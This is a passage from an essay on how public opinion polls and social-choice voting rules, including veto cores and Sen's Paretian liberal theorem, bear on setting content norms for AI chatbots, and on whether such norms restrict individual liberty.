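Both kinds of people in the bottom row might say in a survey that an AI should not write horror, but only one kind wants to restrict other people.

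One researcher read all the answers and coded whether each respondent wanted, rejected or had mixed feelings about any of about fifty values. A second researcher independently coded a tenth of the answers. Their agreement was moderate (0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so small differences in the results mean little. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of respondents, and every other value was requested by less than a quarter.

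The most widely rejected trait was trying to influence the user, which about 18% of respondents opposed and only 12 out of 1,500 wanted. Some opponents wanted the AI to "leave the decision to the human", while others worried about political or commercial bias. The 18% combines both concerns, so it doesn't measure how many people were defending the user's freedom to decide. It is still striking that respondents raised influence without being asked about it. A norm against steering also causes little conflict between people, since someone who wants to make up their own mind loses nothing if everyone else can do the same.

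Opinion was more divided on guardrails, the restrictions that stop a model from producing certain content. Only 11% of respondents mentioned them. Of those, 65% wanted them, 23% rejected them and the rest had mixed feelings. Some respondents wanted no topic refused, and one wrote that the AI "should never refuse to discuss a certain topic". Others wanted to be able to override restrictions after a warning. Still others wrote that the AI should avoid something unless the user asked for it, which effectively proposes a default. A method that only records which of two answers people prefer would not have recorded that proposal.

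The low figure for guardrails doesn't show that most people oppose them or don't care. Respondents wrote about 40 words on whatever came to mind, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale warn that people may not mention things they take for granted. A separate category, protection from danger, included requests such as not helping terrorists, and 21% of respondents asked for that kind of protection.

### What people would forbid

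Surveys that ask directly about restrictions get much more restrictive answers. In January and April 2026, the polling company YouGov asked Americans whether "publicly available AI tools should or should not be allowed to do the following", and listed 15 uses. YouGov's *AI tools should not be allowed to make undressed images say Britons* reports Britons' answers to similar questions. The table gives percentages for some of the uses. The American figures come from YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), the April poll of 1,082 people.

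| Use | US: allow | US: do not allow | Britain: do not allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech against protected groups | 5 | 85 | 92–97 |
| "Undressed" images of real adults | 11 | 76 | 87 |
| Recommending how people should vote | 8 | 73 | – |
| Realistic images of public figures | 21 | 59 | 72 |
| Medical information, without definitive diagnoses or treatment plans | 27 | 54 | – |
| Personalised legal advice | 27 | 45 | – |
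| Advice on investments and finance | 39 | 34 | – |

Hate speech and undressed images can injure people who never agreed to take part, so large majorities against them are weak evidence of external preferences. Medical information is a better test because the person who asks for it usually bears most of the risk. Twice as many Americans would forbid AI to provide it as would allow it. The January poll, YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026), found the same split. People with family incomes under $50,000, who probably find doctors hardest to afford, were the least willing to allow it (22%, compared with 37% of those with incomes of $100,000 or more).

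These polls do not show that Americans want AI to refuse erotica, because none of the 15 uses is fiction for consenting adults. The sexual items are all about children, real people who have not consented, or "undressed" images of real adults. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which an advocacy group commissioned, is a little more relevant. It found that 39% of American voters were very concerned, and 24% somewhat concerned, about "chatbots that are designed to form romantic relationships with users". But people can be concerned about something, as many are about alcohol, without wanting to ban it. Outside AI, PRRI's *Americans’ Views on Pornography* found that 58% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans in 2025 thought pornography should be legal in all or most cases, so a vote on erotica could depend a good deal on who took part.

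*Who in The World Supports Free Speech?* (Skaaning and Krishnarajan, 2025) reports the widest comparison between countries, a survey of 33 from October 2024. According to The Future of Free Speech (2025), the think tank behind the survey, majorities in all 33 supported free speech in general, ranging from 54% to 88%. Support for letting AI produce offensive material was much lower. FIRE's *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators*, by the think tank's executive director, reports that fewer than half in every country accepted AI content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag. Support for allowing deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) of politicians never exceeded 38%. People were also more willing to have governments and companies restrict AI than to have them restrict social media. Reason reports that tolerance of sensitive AI content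 in the United States was 21.5%, while support for government regulation of it was 53%.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, suggest a reason for the gap between attitudes to speech in general and to AI content. In March 2024, they asked 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans how important various criteria were to them when choosing AI-enabled services. Having measures to prevent "illegal, dangerous, or harmful content" scored 5.65 out of 7 in the United States and 5.29 in Germany. Strong supporters of free speech rated this slightly higher than others did, although earlier research had often found them resistant to social media moderation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think people may not regard a machine's output as speech that deserves the same protection. If they are right, people who would oppose banning a novelist from writing something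 might still support banning a chatbot from writing it.

Despite the words "for you", this question isn't quite limited to personal preferences. A person choosing a service for a household with children may give a high score because they want it to block harmful content there, with no wish to block anything on a neighbour's phone. Another may give a high score because they want the company's safeguards to stop criminals from using the service.

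### One's own use and other people's

The April 2026 YouGov poll is unusual because it asked Americans both about their own use of AI and about what AI should be allowed to do. It found that 30% had used AI to get health advice and another 22% would consider it, but only 27% thought AI tools should be allowed to provide medical information. Even if everyone in that 27% was a user or potential user, about a quarter of Americans had sought health advice from AI, or would consider it, but did not say AI tools should be allowed to provide medical information.

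People seem to be refusing to others what they accept for themselves, but there are other possible explanations. "Health advice" might mean tips on sleep or diet, while the item on medical information may have put people off by mentioning diagnoses and treatment plans. Some of the quarter answered "don't know". Others may have tried AI, received bad advice and decided that nobody, including themselves, should rely on it. YouGov also showed each item to a random part of the sample, so in some cases different people answered the two questions.

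Other surveys cover either what people want for themselves or what they want for others, but not both. In YouGov's *Do you think you could ever have an erotic or sexualized relationship* (2025), 81% of 5,484 American adults ruled out such a relationship with an AI companion. This measures how many people might want one, not how many would stop others from having one. A Pew Research Center survey found that 73% of Americans think AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God. This question does concern other people, and it touches religious liberty, which Constant wanted to protect from any majority. But respondents may have meant that AI is a poor spiritual adviser, not that such advice should be banned. Some people do want such conversations. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, found that a quarter of Britons who use chatbots at least weekly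 have deep conversations with them at least occasionally, on subjects such as religion, morality and politics.

### Two readings of the evidence

On one reading, the public wants AI restricted. Majorities would forbid AI from doing some things that people can legally do, such as giving medical information, and in 33 countries most people would not accept AI content that mocks religion. The votes on chatbot romance at Meta's 2023 forum fit this reading. If so, giving the public more power over AI norms would probably leave individuals with fewer options.

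On the other reading, the public is more permissive than the companies. OpenAI's participants wanted its model to do more with politics and sex than the company's rulebook allowed. FIRE's *Voters strongly support prioritizing freedom of speech in potential AI regulation* (2025) reports a May 2025 poll of American voters in which 47% put protecting free speech in politics first, even if that let some deceptive content through. But 41% put protecting people from misinformation first, so the "strongly" in the title overstates the result. FIRE also reports that 60% thought AI-generated content was a greater threat to elections than government regulation of it. FIRE campaigns for free speech, and the question was about laws rather than what a company's model should do.

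More surveys, from more countries, support the restrictive reading. But the largest majorities in those surveys concern harm to third parties, and the results on religion and the flag do not show whether people would object to something that only the person who asked for it would see. The permissive reading relies heavily on OpenAI's rankings, which may record only people's own tastes. Answers that mix what people want for themselves with what they want for everyone cannot confirm either reading. Anthropic's vote does not help, because its two broad statements on liberty were excluded for lack of consensus.

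### An experiment that would separate them

Researchers could learn much more by randomly assigning adults to three groups and asking each about the same requests in different words. The first group would say whether a chatbot should write a very frightening story if they themselves asked for one. The second would say whether it should do so if "another adult" asked. The third would answer the usual vague question of how a chatbot should respond to such a request. Because the groups were assigned at random, any consistent difference in their answers would come from the wording.

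The requests should include some that affect almost nobody but the person asking, such as a horror story, explicit fiction about invented adults or a joke about a religion. The question should state that nobody else will see the result, so that people don't favour refusal out of fear that it will spread. The list should also include medical information, where users take a risk themselves, and, for comparison, a fake nude picture of a neighbour, which people who care about liberty can consistently reject. A few weeks later, the first two groups would answer each other's version. This would show how many people belong in each cell of the table above, and the delay would make them less likely to repeat an answer just to seem consistent.

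Answering a survey has no consequences, so some participants should also make a choice that does. Each would use a chatbot for two weeks, choose its settings, and then vote on whether to lock any of those settings for all the other participants. Someone who turns horror off but votes against locking that setting has only a personal preference. A vote to lock it would express an external preference in Dworkin's sense, unless the voter feared harm to someone else, so the researchers should ask for reasons.

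The restrictive reading would be right about the cases that matter most for individual freedom if most people voted to lock settings that affect only the user, while the permissive reading would be right if most of those who turned something off left others free to turn it on. Answers from the group asked the vague question would help interpret earlier surveys. If they matched the answers of people asked about themselves, the earlier results would mostly reflect people's preferences for their own use, and a company that turned those results into rules for everyone would be imposing restrictions few people had asked for.

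Researchers would need nearly 1,600 people in each group in each country to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points, if about half of people favour refusal.

Researchers should also ask their questions before showing anyone a chatbot's answer. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), 480 American users judged chatbot responses that ranged from full help to flat refusal. The model's actual response strongly predicted how participants thought it should respond, even after the researchers accounted for why the user was asking. People who are used to chatbots that refuse horror stories may therefore come to think refusing is right. A company that then surveyed them would partly be measuring the effect of its own earlier rules. For this reason, researchers should repeat the experiment as models change and record which assistants the participants normally use.

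## Voting rules that protect minorities, and what they leave unprotected

Suppose most people in such an experiment voted to lock everyone's chatbot to gentle stories. A company might still hope to protect the minority by counting the votes differently. The usual way of training models on human feedback offers minorities little protection, because it compresses everyone's preferences into "a single, universally applicable" reward signal, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). But social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, has produced rules that treat minorities better.

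### Collective consent

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies what it calls collective consent. Each voter ranks a set of options and marks the ones they find acceptable. The voting rule then returns the set of options that society permits, which can include every option or none. The choice among the permitted options is "decided downstream". This is a promising start from Berlin's point of view, because a company could let each user choose from the permitted set, whereas an election with one winner would leave them no choice.

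Dong and colleagues give three reasons for society to withhold consent from an option: too few people accept it, permitting it would place a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option is available. For example, if everybody accepts one option, it is hard to justify permitting another that somebody rejects. Dong and colleagues also want the rule to be accountable, so that anyone can find out which voters or better options caused an option to be excluded.

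### Thresholds and vetoes

An approval threshold permits an option if at least a set share of voters, such as half, accept it, and excludes it otherwise. Dong and colleagues prove that this is the only kind of rule that judges each option separately, treats voters equally, treats equally rated options alike, and never drops an option because one more person accepts it.

A threshold's weakness is that it counts only how many voters reject an option. It treats 30% who are scattered and object mildly the same as 30% who are united and consider the option one of the worst available. Group-aware consensus, the score used in Anthropic's experiment, addresses this by having software sort voters into groups first. A veto core needs no sorting, because it gives blocking power to any set of voters who agree closely enough.

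The idea comes from the economist Hervé Moulin, who in 1981 gave every coalition vetoes in proportion to its size, as *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) recounts. Moulin also proved that at least one option always survives, according to *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023). But Moulin's rule uses only rankings, so people can help to block something they find perfectly acceptable. The Disapproval Veto Core, which Dong and colleagues developed from it, does not allow this. In an electorate of n voters, a coalition S with |S| members blocks an option if all of them disapprove of it and

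share of options that every member ranks above it > 1 − |S|/n

The required share falls as the coalition grows, so a small coalition can block only options near the bottom of its members' rankings, while a large one can also block options it dislikes only moderately.

Suppose there are ten voters and ten options, and three of the voters disapprove of every option and rank them all in the same order. These three can block an option if they all prefer more than 1 − 3/10, or 70%, of the options to it. They prefer nine options to their last choice and eight to their second-last, so they can block both however the other seven vote. They prefer only seven to their third-last choice, which is exactly 70%, so they cannot block it. If their rankings had differed a great deal, they might have been unable to block anything, because an option counts towards the 70% only if all three prefer it.

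The Disapproval Veto Core can permit an option that hardly anyone accepts if the people who reject it disagree about what would be better. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core prevents this by replacing n in the formula with the number of people who accept the option. If the other seven voters accept everything, the required share for the coalition of three falls to 1 − 3/7, or about 57%. The three then need only six options ranked above the one they want to block, so they can block their bottom four. If more people reject an option than accept it, those who reject it can block it however they rank the options, so an option passes only if at least half of the voters accept it.

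Dong and colleagues could have given majorities this power more simply by doubling every coalition's vetoes, but that would also have doubled the power of very small groups. Under the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, a united group with 5% of the voters can block about 5.3% of the options, only slightly more than its proportional share, while one with 40% can block about 67%.

Neither core excludes an option just because a better one exists. To remove such options, Dong and colleagues apply another rule, the disapproval Smith set, to the options that survive the Approval-Weighted Veto Core. This rule compares options in pairs, and a voter counts in favour of one option if they accept it and reject the other, or if they reject both but prefer it. An option stays in the set if it wins or ties against every other option, directly or through a chain of such results. When there are options that everybody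 accepts, only those remain.

### Results on five datasets

Dong and colleagues tested the rules on five datasets. One was Hitzig and colleagues' CoVal data, whose participants could also flag AI answers as unacceptable. Another came from surveys about real elections. The kidney data combined 301 people's priorities for allocating kidneys with simulated patients. The Moral Machine data used models of 137 countries' views on dilemmas for self-driving cars. The fifth dataset consisted of wholly synthetic elections. The table shows how often two of the rules permitted something that one of the other principles would exclude.

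| Dataset | Elections | A majority threshold permitted an option that the Disapproval Veto Core blocks | The Disapproval Veto Core permitted an option that fewer than half accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers (CoVal) | 319 | 50 | 52 |
| Political elections | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Kidney allocation | 60 | 37 | 60 |
| Moral Machine | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Synthetic | 600 | 115 | 347 |

The Approval-Weighted Veto Core did neither of these things in any election, as the theory guarantees, and it permitted roughly as many options as the majority threshold did. Adding the disapproval Smith set sharply reduced the number of permitted options, often to only about one out of 100 in the kidney data.

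These figures show that the principles conflict in realistic cases, but not how often they would conflict in practice. Only the AI answers and the political surveys include people's own judgments of which options were acceptable. For the kidney and Moral Machine data, Dong and colleagues used a formula to infer acceptance. They also left out requests for which nobody had flagged an AI answer, so the remaining 319 contain more disagreement than the original set.

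### A veto over other people's reading

Suppose the ten options are kinds of story that a chatbot may write for an adult who asks, from a bedtime tale to a very frightening one. Seven of the ten voters are happy for it to write all of them. The other three think chatbots should not write fiction at all, and object most to the frightening kind. Nobody has to read the stories. The definitions above give the following results.

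| Rule | What the three can block | Kinds of story that anyone can get |
|---|---|---|
| Majority threshold | Nothing | 10 |
| Disapproval Veto Core | The two kinds they like least | 8 |
| Approval-Weighted Veto Core | The four kinds they like least | 6 |
| Approval-Weighted Veto Core, then disapproval Smith set | Everything except the kind they dislike least | 1 |

Each step down the table gives the three more protection and leaves the other seven with less to read. The three gain only the knowledge that other people are not reading these stories. In the last row, the seven have no influence on the comparisons between pairs, because they accept both stories in every pair. The three therefore decide alone which kind remains, and all ten voters get the story that the three, who oppose AI fiction, find least objectionable.

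The vetoes let a coalition remove an option from the permitted set but not keep one in it, so they would not help a minority that wanted something others disapproved of. If three of ten voters liked frightening stories and the other seven disapproved of them, the Approval-Weighted Veto Core would forbid the stories, because fewer than half of the voters accept them.

The Disapproval Veto Core is more permissive of unusual tastes. In the political data, the least popular option it permitted was typically acceptable to only 4% of voters. Dong and colleagues regard this as a dramatic failure. It would be one in choosing a president, but it looks more like tolerance when people are choosing what to read at home, because a book that 4% of people like and the rest leave alone harms nobody else. Dong and colleagues argue that without sufficient support there is "no democratic backing" for society's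 consent to an option, but Mill and Constant would have questioned why an adult needs society's backing to choose a book.

The effect also appears in the data on real AI answers. In 175 of the 319 elections, at least one answer had no flags. The majority threshold permitted 310 other answers in those elections, and the Approval-Weighted Veto Core permitted 230. Minority vetoes removed the 80 in between, all of which at least half of the participants had accepted. The disapproval Smith set would also have removed the remaining 230, because each had at least one objector and an alternative with none.

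A small group can block an answer. A typical request has 17 judges, and if four of them flag an answer and rank it last, the Approval-Weighted Veto Core removes it even if the other 13 accept it. Three judges would not be enough. Dong and colleagues assume that voters answer truthfully and leave open whether their rules reward people who don't. Someone who only mildly dislikes an answer could flag it and rank it last to help a coalition block it.

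Participants had ranked the answers twice, once by personal preference and once by what would be best for the world, and Dong and colleagues used the personal rankings. That makes sense for a test of voting rules, but a company that did the same would be using what people want for themselves to decide what others may have. The flags are also ambiguous. A person might flag an answer that tells everyone to give up beef because they think diet is a personal choice. That flag could help withhold the answer from a user who wanted to hear the case for giving up beef.

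Legislatures have had similar trouble with minority vetoes. On 2 November 2015, the Northern Ireland Assembly voted 53 to 52 for same-sex marriage, but the Democratic Unionist Party blocked it with a petition of concern, a device that dates from the Good Friday Agreement and was meant to protect minorities. DW's *Northern Ireland votes on same-sex marriage* (2015) explains that a motion then needs the support of 60% of voting members, including at least 40% of the nationalists and 40% of the unionists. Amnesty International called it ironic to use the device to deny a minority a fundamental right, according to The Conversation's *How a majority vote for marriage equality in Northern Ireland was blocked*.

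The petition of concern is not a veto core, but opponents of the bill used it to restrict only other people, since the bill would have left the opponents themselves free to marry as before. They may have seen marriage as a public institution rather than a private choice. Gay couples had no veto of their own, because the petition protected unionists and nationalists.

In Berlin's terms, a veto rule changes the source of control by moving some power from the majority to minorities large and united enough to use the veto. The area of control stays the same, because all ten kinds of story are still on the ballot and each reader still needs the others' permission. The veto makes that permission harder to get, since a reader must satisfy both the majority and every minority able to block the choice.

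Dong and colleagues do not claim to protect individual liberty. Several of their examples are decisions that no individual could make alone, such as what the operators of an automated electricity grid should let it do without human approval. But they also mention language models' responses, many of which affect only the person who asked.

### Vetoes against burdens and bans

The best reply to this criticism is that many options are things that other people would do to the minority, so a veto over them protects negative liberty directly. The economists' case for requiring unanimous consent starts from costs that some people impose on others. *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter by James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, begins with private activities of this kind, such as drilling by many separate owners into a shared pool of oil. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) notes that researchers have applied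 Moulin's veto core to the siting of wind farms and the management of spent nuclear fuel. A wind farm affects the people who live near it, and a village with a veto can block the sites that would be worst for it.

Some AI norms also impose burdens. Suppose the ten options are possible privacy rules, and the two harshest would have the assistant report conversations about an unpopular faith to the police. If seven voters accept all ten rules and the three who hold that faith disapprove of all of them, a majority threshold permits the reporting. The Disapproval Veto Core lets those three block both reporting rules. It works here because the voters who object are also the ones the rules would harm.

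Allowing a model to produce something can also burden other people. If the option is to let a chatbot make fake nude pictures of real people, those who fear being depicted have good reason to want a veto. A voting rule could count only the objections of people whom an option affects, but a formula based on rankings cannot determine who those people are. The horror story depicts no real person, yet the three opponents of AI fiction might argue that living in a society full of machine-written stories affects them too.

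Another part of the reply is that a ban can itself be an option. The organisers could ask whether to permit a rule against frightening stories, instead of whether to permit the stories, and horror readers could then try to block the rule. This is an advantage over a simple majority vote, where they couldn't stop it. How much it helps depends on what else is on the ballot.

### How the ballot describes the options

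Suppose voters choose between a chatbot that refuses to write frightening stories and one that writes them. Under the Disapproval Veto Core, three horror readers among ten voters can block refusal only if they prefer more than 70% of the options on the ballot to it. Here they prefer one of the two options, or 50%, so they cannot block it. If the ballot had four options and they preferred the other three to refusal, they could block it, because those three make up 75% of the ballot. Their protection therefore depends on how many options the organisers list, regardless of how much the ban would harm them.

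Adding options can also weaken the minority's veto, so whoever chooses the options can influence the result even if the votes are counted honestly. Suppose the organisers list nine slightly different bans, such as refusing all ghost stories, refusing only violent ones or softening every ending, along with one option that leaves adults free to ask for what they like. The three horror readers disapprove of all nine bans, and the other seven voters accept them all. The Disapproval Veto Core lets the three block two bans, leaving seven, and the Approval-Weighted Veto Core lets them block four, leaving five. With nine permissive options and one ban, they could block the ban under either rule.

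The Approval-Weighted Veto Core may also permit nothing at all. This happens on the earlier ballot with two options if six voters accept only writing the stories and four accept only refusing them. The six can block refusal because they outnumber the people who accept it. The four can block writing because they prefer half of the options to it, and the rule requires only more than a third (1 − 4/6). But the chatbot still has to either write or refuse when somebody asks for a story. The four get their way if the company treats the empty set as a reason to refuse, while the six get theirs if it lets the chatbot write whatever society has not agreed to forbid.

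The Approval-Weighted Veto Core can permit nothing even when voters largely agree. In an example from Dong and colleagues, this happens although every option but one is acceptable to all but one voter. With ten voters, there would be ten stories, each accepted by nine people, and an eleventh that nobody accepts. One objector can block each of the ten stories because, when there are more options than voters, even one person counts as a united group. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that permitting all ten might also be reasonable if less protection for minorities suited the case. Permitting all ten seems the obvious choice for stories that people read alone.

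Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, argues that politics can provide neither unanimity nor a universal right of consent, and that people seem unable to escape the authority of others. In the ballot with two options, for example, some voters will have rejected whatever the chatbot ends up doing. Any veto has to favour some starting point, and the people content with that point gain most from the veto. In Northern Ireland, the veto preserved an existing ban on same-sex marriage. If same-sex marriage had already been legal, the same veto could have protected it from repeal.

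A company that used one of these rules would therefore have to publish more than the rule. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that researchers report what a safety constraint restricts, who defined it, and whether it suppresses some populations more than others. The first two are close to Berlin's two questions. The paper also lists user choice, alongside consensus and other methods of combining preferences, as a way to handle disagreement. An organiser could put user choice on the ballot by adding an option to let each adult decide whether to have frightening stories. But a united minority could veto that option, like any other, by ranking it last.

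## Sen's theorem: two people's private choices against unanimous preference

A company worried about minorities could go further than any veto and act only on preferences that every user shares, so that nobody is outvoted. The economist Amartya Sen proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that even this approach can conflict with individual choice. The paper starts from the common complaint that majority decision is illiberal. On this view, if you prefer pink walls to white ones, and nothing else in society changes, society should let you have them, even if most of the community would like your walls white. Sen's theorem extends the complaint from majority preferences to unanimous ones.

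### The three conditions

The theorem is about rules that use each person's ranking of the options to choose at least one option for society. An option is a complete description of how things could be for everyone, so it might specify the colour of every wall in town. Sen asks whether such a rule can meet three conditions.

Universal domain requires the rule to give an answer whatever consistent rankings people have. The organisers can't exclude a ranking for being spiteful or for concerning other people's business.

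Under the Pareto condition, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, if every person prefers x to y, the rule must not choose y when x is available. The condition doesn't apply if even one person disagrees or has no preference between the two.

Minimal liberalism requires at least two people to be decisive over at least one pair of options each. A person is decisive over x and y if society never chooses the one they like less when both are available. Sen intends the two options to differ only in something private to that person, such as the colour of their bedroom walls. Most liberals would want everyone to decide many such things, but Sen requires very little so that the theorem also covers every more generous version.

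Sen proved that if a rule always gives an answer and never goes against a unanimous preference, it can guarantee this kind of liberty to at most one person.

### Prude, Lewd and the shared model

Sen's example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The same proof works with a chatbot. Suppose a company runs one model for these two adults and is considering three norms: the model may write explicit fiction for Prude only (p), for Lewd only (l) or for no one (n).

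Prude would most like the model to write no explicit fiction. If it does write some, Prude would rather read it than let Lewd read it, because Lewd might enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because Lewd thinks it would do Prude a lot of good. Lewd's second choice is to read it, and the last is for nobody to read it, which Lewd considers a waste.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
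|---|---|---|---|
| **Prude** | n (no one) | p (Prude only) | l (Lewd only) |
| **Lewd** | p (Prude only) | l (Lewd only) | n (no one) |

Options n and p differ only in what the model writes for Prude, so Prude should decide between them. Prude prefers n, which rules out p. Options l and n differ only in what the model writes for Lewd, and Lewd's preference for l rules out n. That leaves l, but both people prefer p to l, so the Pareto condition rules out l as well. Whichever norm the company adopts, it must override either someone's private choice or a preference that everyone shares.

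In this example the two pairs have one option, n, in common. A full proof also has to cover identical pairs and pairs with no option in common, as Geist (2009) sets out in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, a lecture on Sen's paper. If Prude and Lewd are decisive over the same pair, their rights conflict when they disagree about it. For pairs with no option in common, suppose Prude decides between a and b and ranks the four options d, a, b, c, while Lewd decides between c and d and ranks them b, c, d, a. Prude's right rules out b, and Lewd's rules out d. Both prefer b to c and d to a, so c and a are also ruled out and no option is left. Adding more people doesn't remove the conflict, because universal domain allows the case in which they all share the preferences on which Prude and Lewd agree.

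### Mishra's paper on human feedback

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Sen's theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which was then the usual way of training models on people's choices between answers. Mishra treats the raters who make these choices as voters and makes the generous assumption that they represent the model's users. Mishra also uses Kenneth Arrow's older theorem that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet a few reasonable conditions without making one voter a dictator. Mishra therefore wants companies to disclose the voting rules they use.

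Mishra concludes from Sen's theorem that nobody can democratically train a model that respects every user's private preferences. He instead recommends a family of models, each aligned with a particular task or group of users.

Mishra's example does not show the conflict. In it, two raters rank three outputs about a political party. Output 1 calls the party fascist, Output 2 denies that it is, and Output 3 calls its agenda complicated. Rater A ranks them 3, 1, 2, and Rater B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that liberal values put 3 above 1 and 2 above 3, and that this is inconsistent with the Pareto condition.

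Both raters prefer Output 3 to Output 1, but they agree on no other comparison, so the Pareto condition rules out only Output 1. It doesn't rule out Output 2, because Output 2 is B's favourite. The only protected comparison involving Output 2 also favours it. A company that chose Output 2 would therefore satisfy both axioms.

To reproduce Sen's pattern, B would have to rank the outputs 1, 2, 3. Both raters would then prefer Output 1 to Output 2, and every output would be ruled out. But B is supposed to feel strongly that the party is not fascist, so B would hardly rank Output 1 first. The subject is also a poor choice, because what a shared model tells everybody about a political party is not a private matter for either rater. It is therefore unclear why either should be decisive about it.

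Sen's theorem doesn't depend on Mishra's example, but Mishra's conclusion is still too strong. Mishra claims in the abstract that aligning a model with everyone's values "will always violate" some user's private preferences. Sen proved only that no rule can avoid the conflict for every possible set of rankings, and many sets of rankings cause no conflict. A rule could also respect every private choice if it could sometimes go against a unanimous preference, and Mishra doesn't explain why a democratic rule may never do that.

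Mishra's remedy of building models for smaller groups only partly works. It reduces the number of people who must agree, but Prude and Lewd could easily belong to the same group.

### Other people's private affairs

The conflict depends on Prude and Lewd caring about what the model writes for each other, which makes these external preferences in Dworkin's sense. If each cared only about their own reading, option l would give both what they want, with no explicit fiction for Prude and some for Lewd. The same holds for any number of people and settings. If everyone cares only about their own settings and can have the ones they like best, no alternative can be better for anyone, let alone for everyone.

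A public chatbot would also very rarely meet the theorem's conditions. With a million users, the Pareto condition rules out l only if all million prefer that Prude get the fiction instead of Lewd, so one user with no opinion is enough to keep l available. The theorem is therefore not much use for predicting how often a vote on AI norms will go wrong. It matters because it shows a limit on what a better voting rule can achieve. Majority rule acts on every unanimous preference and on many others, so it will override private choices far more often than the Pareto condition alone. Raising the threshold makes this rarer, but even a threshold of 100% does not make it impossible.

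### A separate setting for each user

In Sen's theorem, society must choose one outcome, but that outcome can treat people differently. A model that had to treat Prude and Lewd alike could write explicit fiction either for both of them or for neither. Choosing between those options changes what both people get, so the choice isn't private to either of them. A uniform norm therefore avoids Sen's conflict only because it leaves no private choices for individuals to make.

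Now suppose the company gives each of them a switch. Sen's example had a single copy of the book, and Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, object that deciding who gets it is an allocation problem for a planner, quite unlike letting people run their own lives. A model, however, can write for both people, which adds a fourth option. Suppose Prude likes this option least and Lewd likes it most, and their other preferences stay the same.

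| | Lewd's switch off | Lewd's switch on |
|---|---|---|
| **Prude's switch off** | No one gets it: Prude's first choice, Lewd's fourth | Lewd only: third choice for both |
| **Prude's switch on** | Prude only: second choice for both | Both get it: Prude's fourth choice, Lewd's first |

Whatever the other does, Prude does better with their own switch off, and Lewd does better with theirs on. So they end up with fiction for Lewd only, although both prefer fiction for Prude only. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leads to a result that is worse for both than another they could have reached.

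Separate settings therefore end the deadlock without reconciling liberty with the Pareto condition. The model now has something definite to do for each user, and neither needs the other's permission. But both would still prefer an arrangement in which Prude receives stories Prude doesn't want and Lewd is refused stories Lewd wants. Someone who thinks society should always satisfy a unanimous preference has to count the lack of that arrangement as a loss. The loss seems small, since the arrangement appeals to them only because each wants to manage the other's reading.

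Some outputs are shared. Mishra imagines a student who would prefer that a classroom assistant not use language they consider racist. If each student has their own assistant, the company can grant this wish without changing anyone else's. But when the whole class reads one screen, the answer affects everyone, so it is harder to call one student's preference about it private. The theorem's conflict is hardest to avoid when outputs can't be separated, but minimal liberalism also tends to be least convincing in those cases.

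### Nozick on the order of decisions

Robert Nozick replied in 1974 that Sen was wrong to treat a right as a preference that society must copy into its own ranking. In a passage that the economist Mezzetti quotes, Nozick argues that people exercise their rights as they choose, and this "fixes some features of the world". Society then chooses among the options that remain, "if there are any choices left to make!"

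Prude turns the fiction off and Lewd turns it on. These two choices determine everything in the example, so there is nothing left to vote on. Their shared preference for p over l is irrelevant because Prude has already ruled out p.

For a model's norms, this would mean letting users settle their own matters before the public votes on anything else. The public could still decide what the model does for adults who haven't stated a preference, or how the company checks ages. A united minority could not veto letting each adult decide, because the public would never vote on that.

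It is hard to know which features of the world each person has a right to decide. Nozick holds that rights must be "co-possible", meaning that everyone can exercise theirs at once. A right to choose one's own stories passes this test, but so does a right to choose everybody's stories, if only one person has it. The test rules out some bad lists of rights but doesn't identify the good one, and people who disagree about whether reading erotica is a private matter will disagree about the list.

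### Gibbard on giving up a right

Allan Gibbard, also writing in 1974, kept the Pareto condition and changed the rights. Karni, in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, describes Gibbard's rights as alienable, meaning their holders can give them up. Geist shows why Prude might want to. If both people insist on their rights, the result is l, which Prude likes least of the original three options. If Prude waives the right to have n instead of p, Lewd's right still rules out n and the unanimous preference still rules out l, leaving p, Prude's second choice.

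This is liberal as a bargain between two adults, but it would be a strange norm for a model, which would write explicit fiction for the person who dislikes it and refuse the person who wants it. The bargain would also be hard to enforce. Prude could leave the stories unread and Lewd could use another chatbot, so each would have to monitor what the other was reading.

A company also could not safely infer a waiver from people's rankings. Prude's ranking shows that Prude would gain from the deal, not that Prude agreed to it. Waivers make more sense when people actually make them. For example, each member of a writing group might ask their assistant to stop drafting prose for them, provided the others do the same.

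Sen preferred to weaken the Pareto condition, and Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, a collection of earlier papers, makes this idea precise. People can prefer something without wanting society to act on that preference. A "liberal" individual, in this technical sense, wants their preferences to count only where these are compatible with what other people prefer in their own protected matters. Prude's and Lewd's protected preferences put l above n and n above p. If Lewd is a liberal, Lewd still hopes that Prude will read the fiction but doesn't want that preference to count. The preference for p over l is then no longer unanimous under the rule, so society can choose l.

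With the same two people and the same tastes, the model writes for Prude under Gibbard's solution and for Lewd under Sen's. Sen's solution fits a model's norms much better, since everyone gets the setting they want for themselves. It needs only one liberal, provided that the rights don't already conflict with each other. But one liberal can protect those rights only because the Pareto condition requires unanimity. Under majority rule, a single liberal removes only one vote, which may not change the outcome.

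### Rights as powers to act

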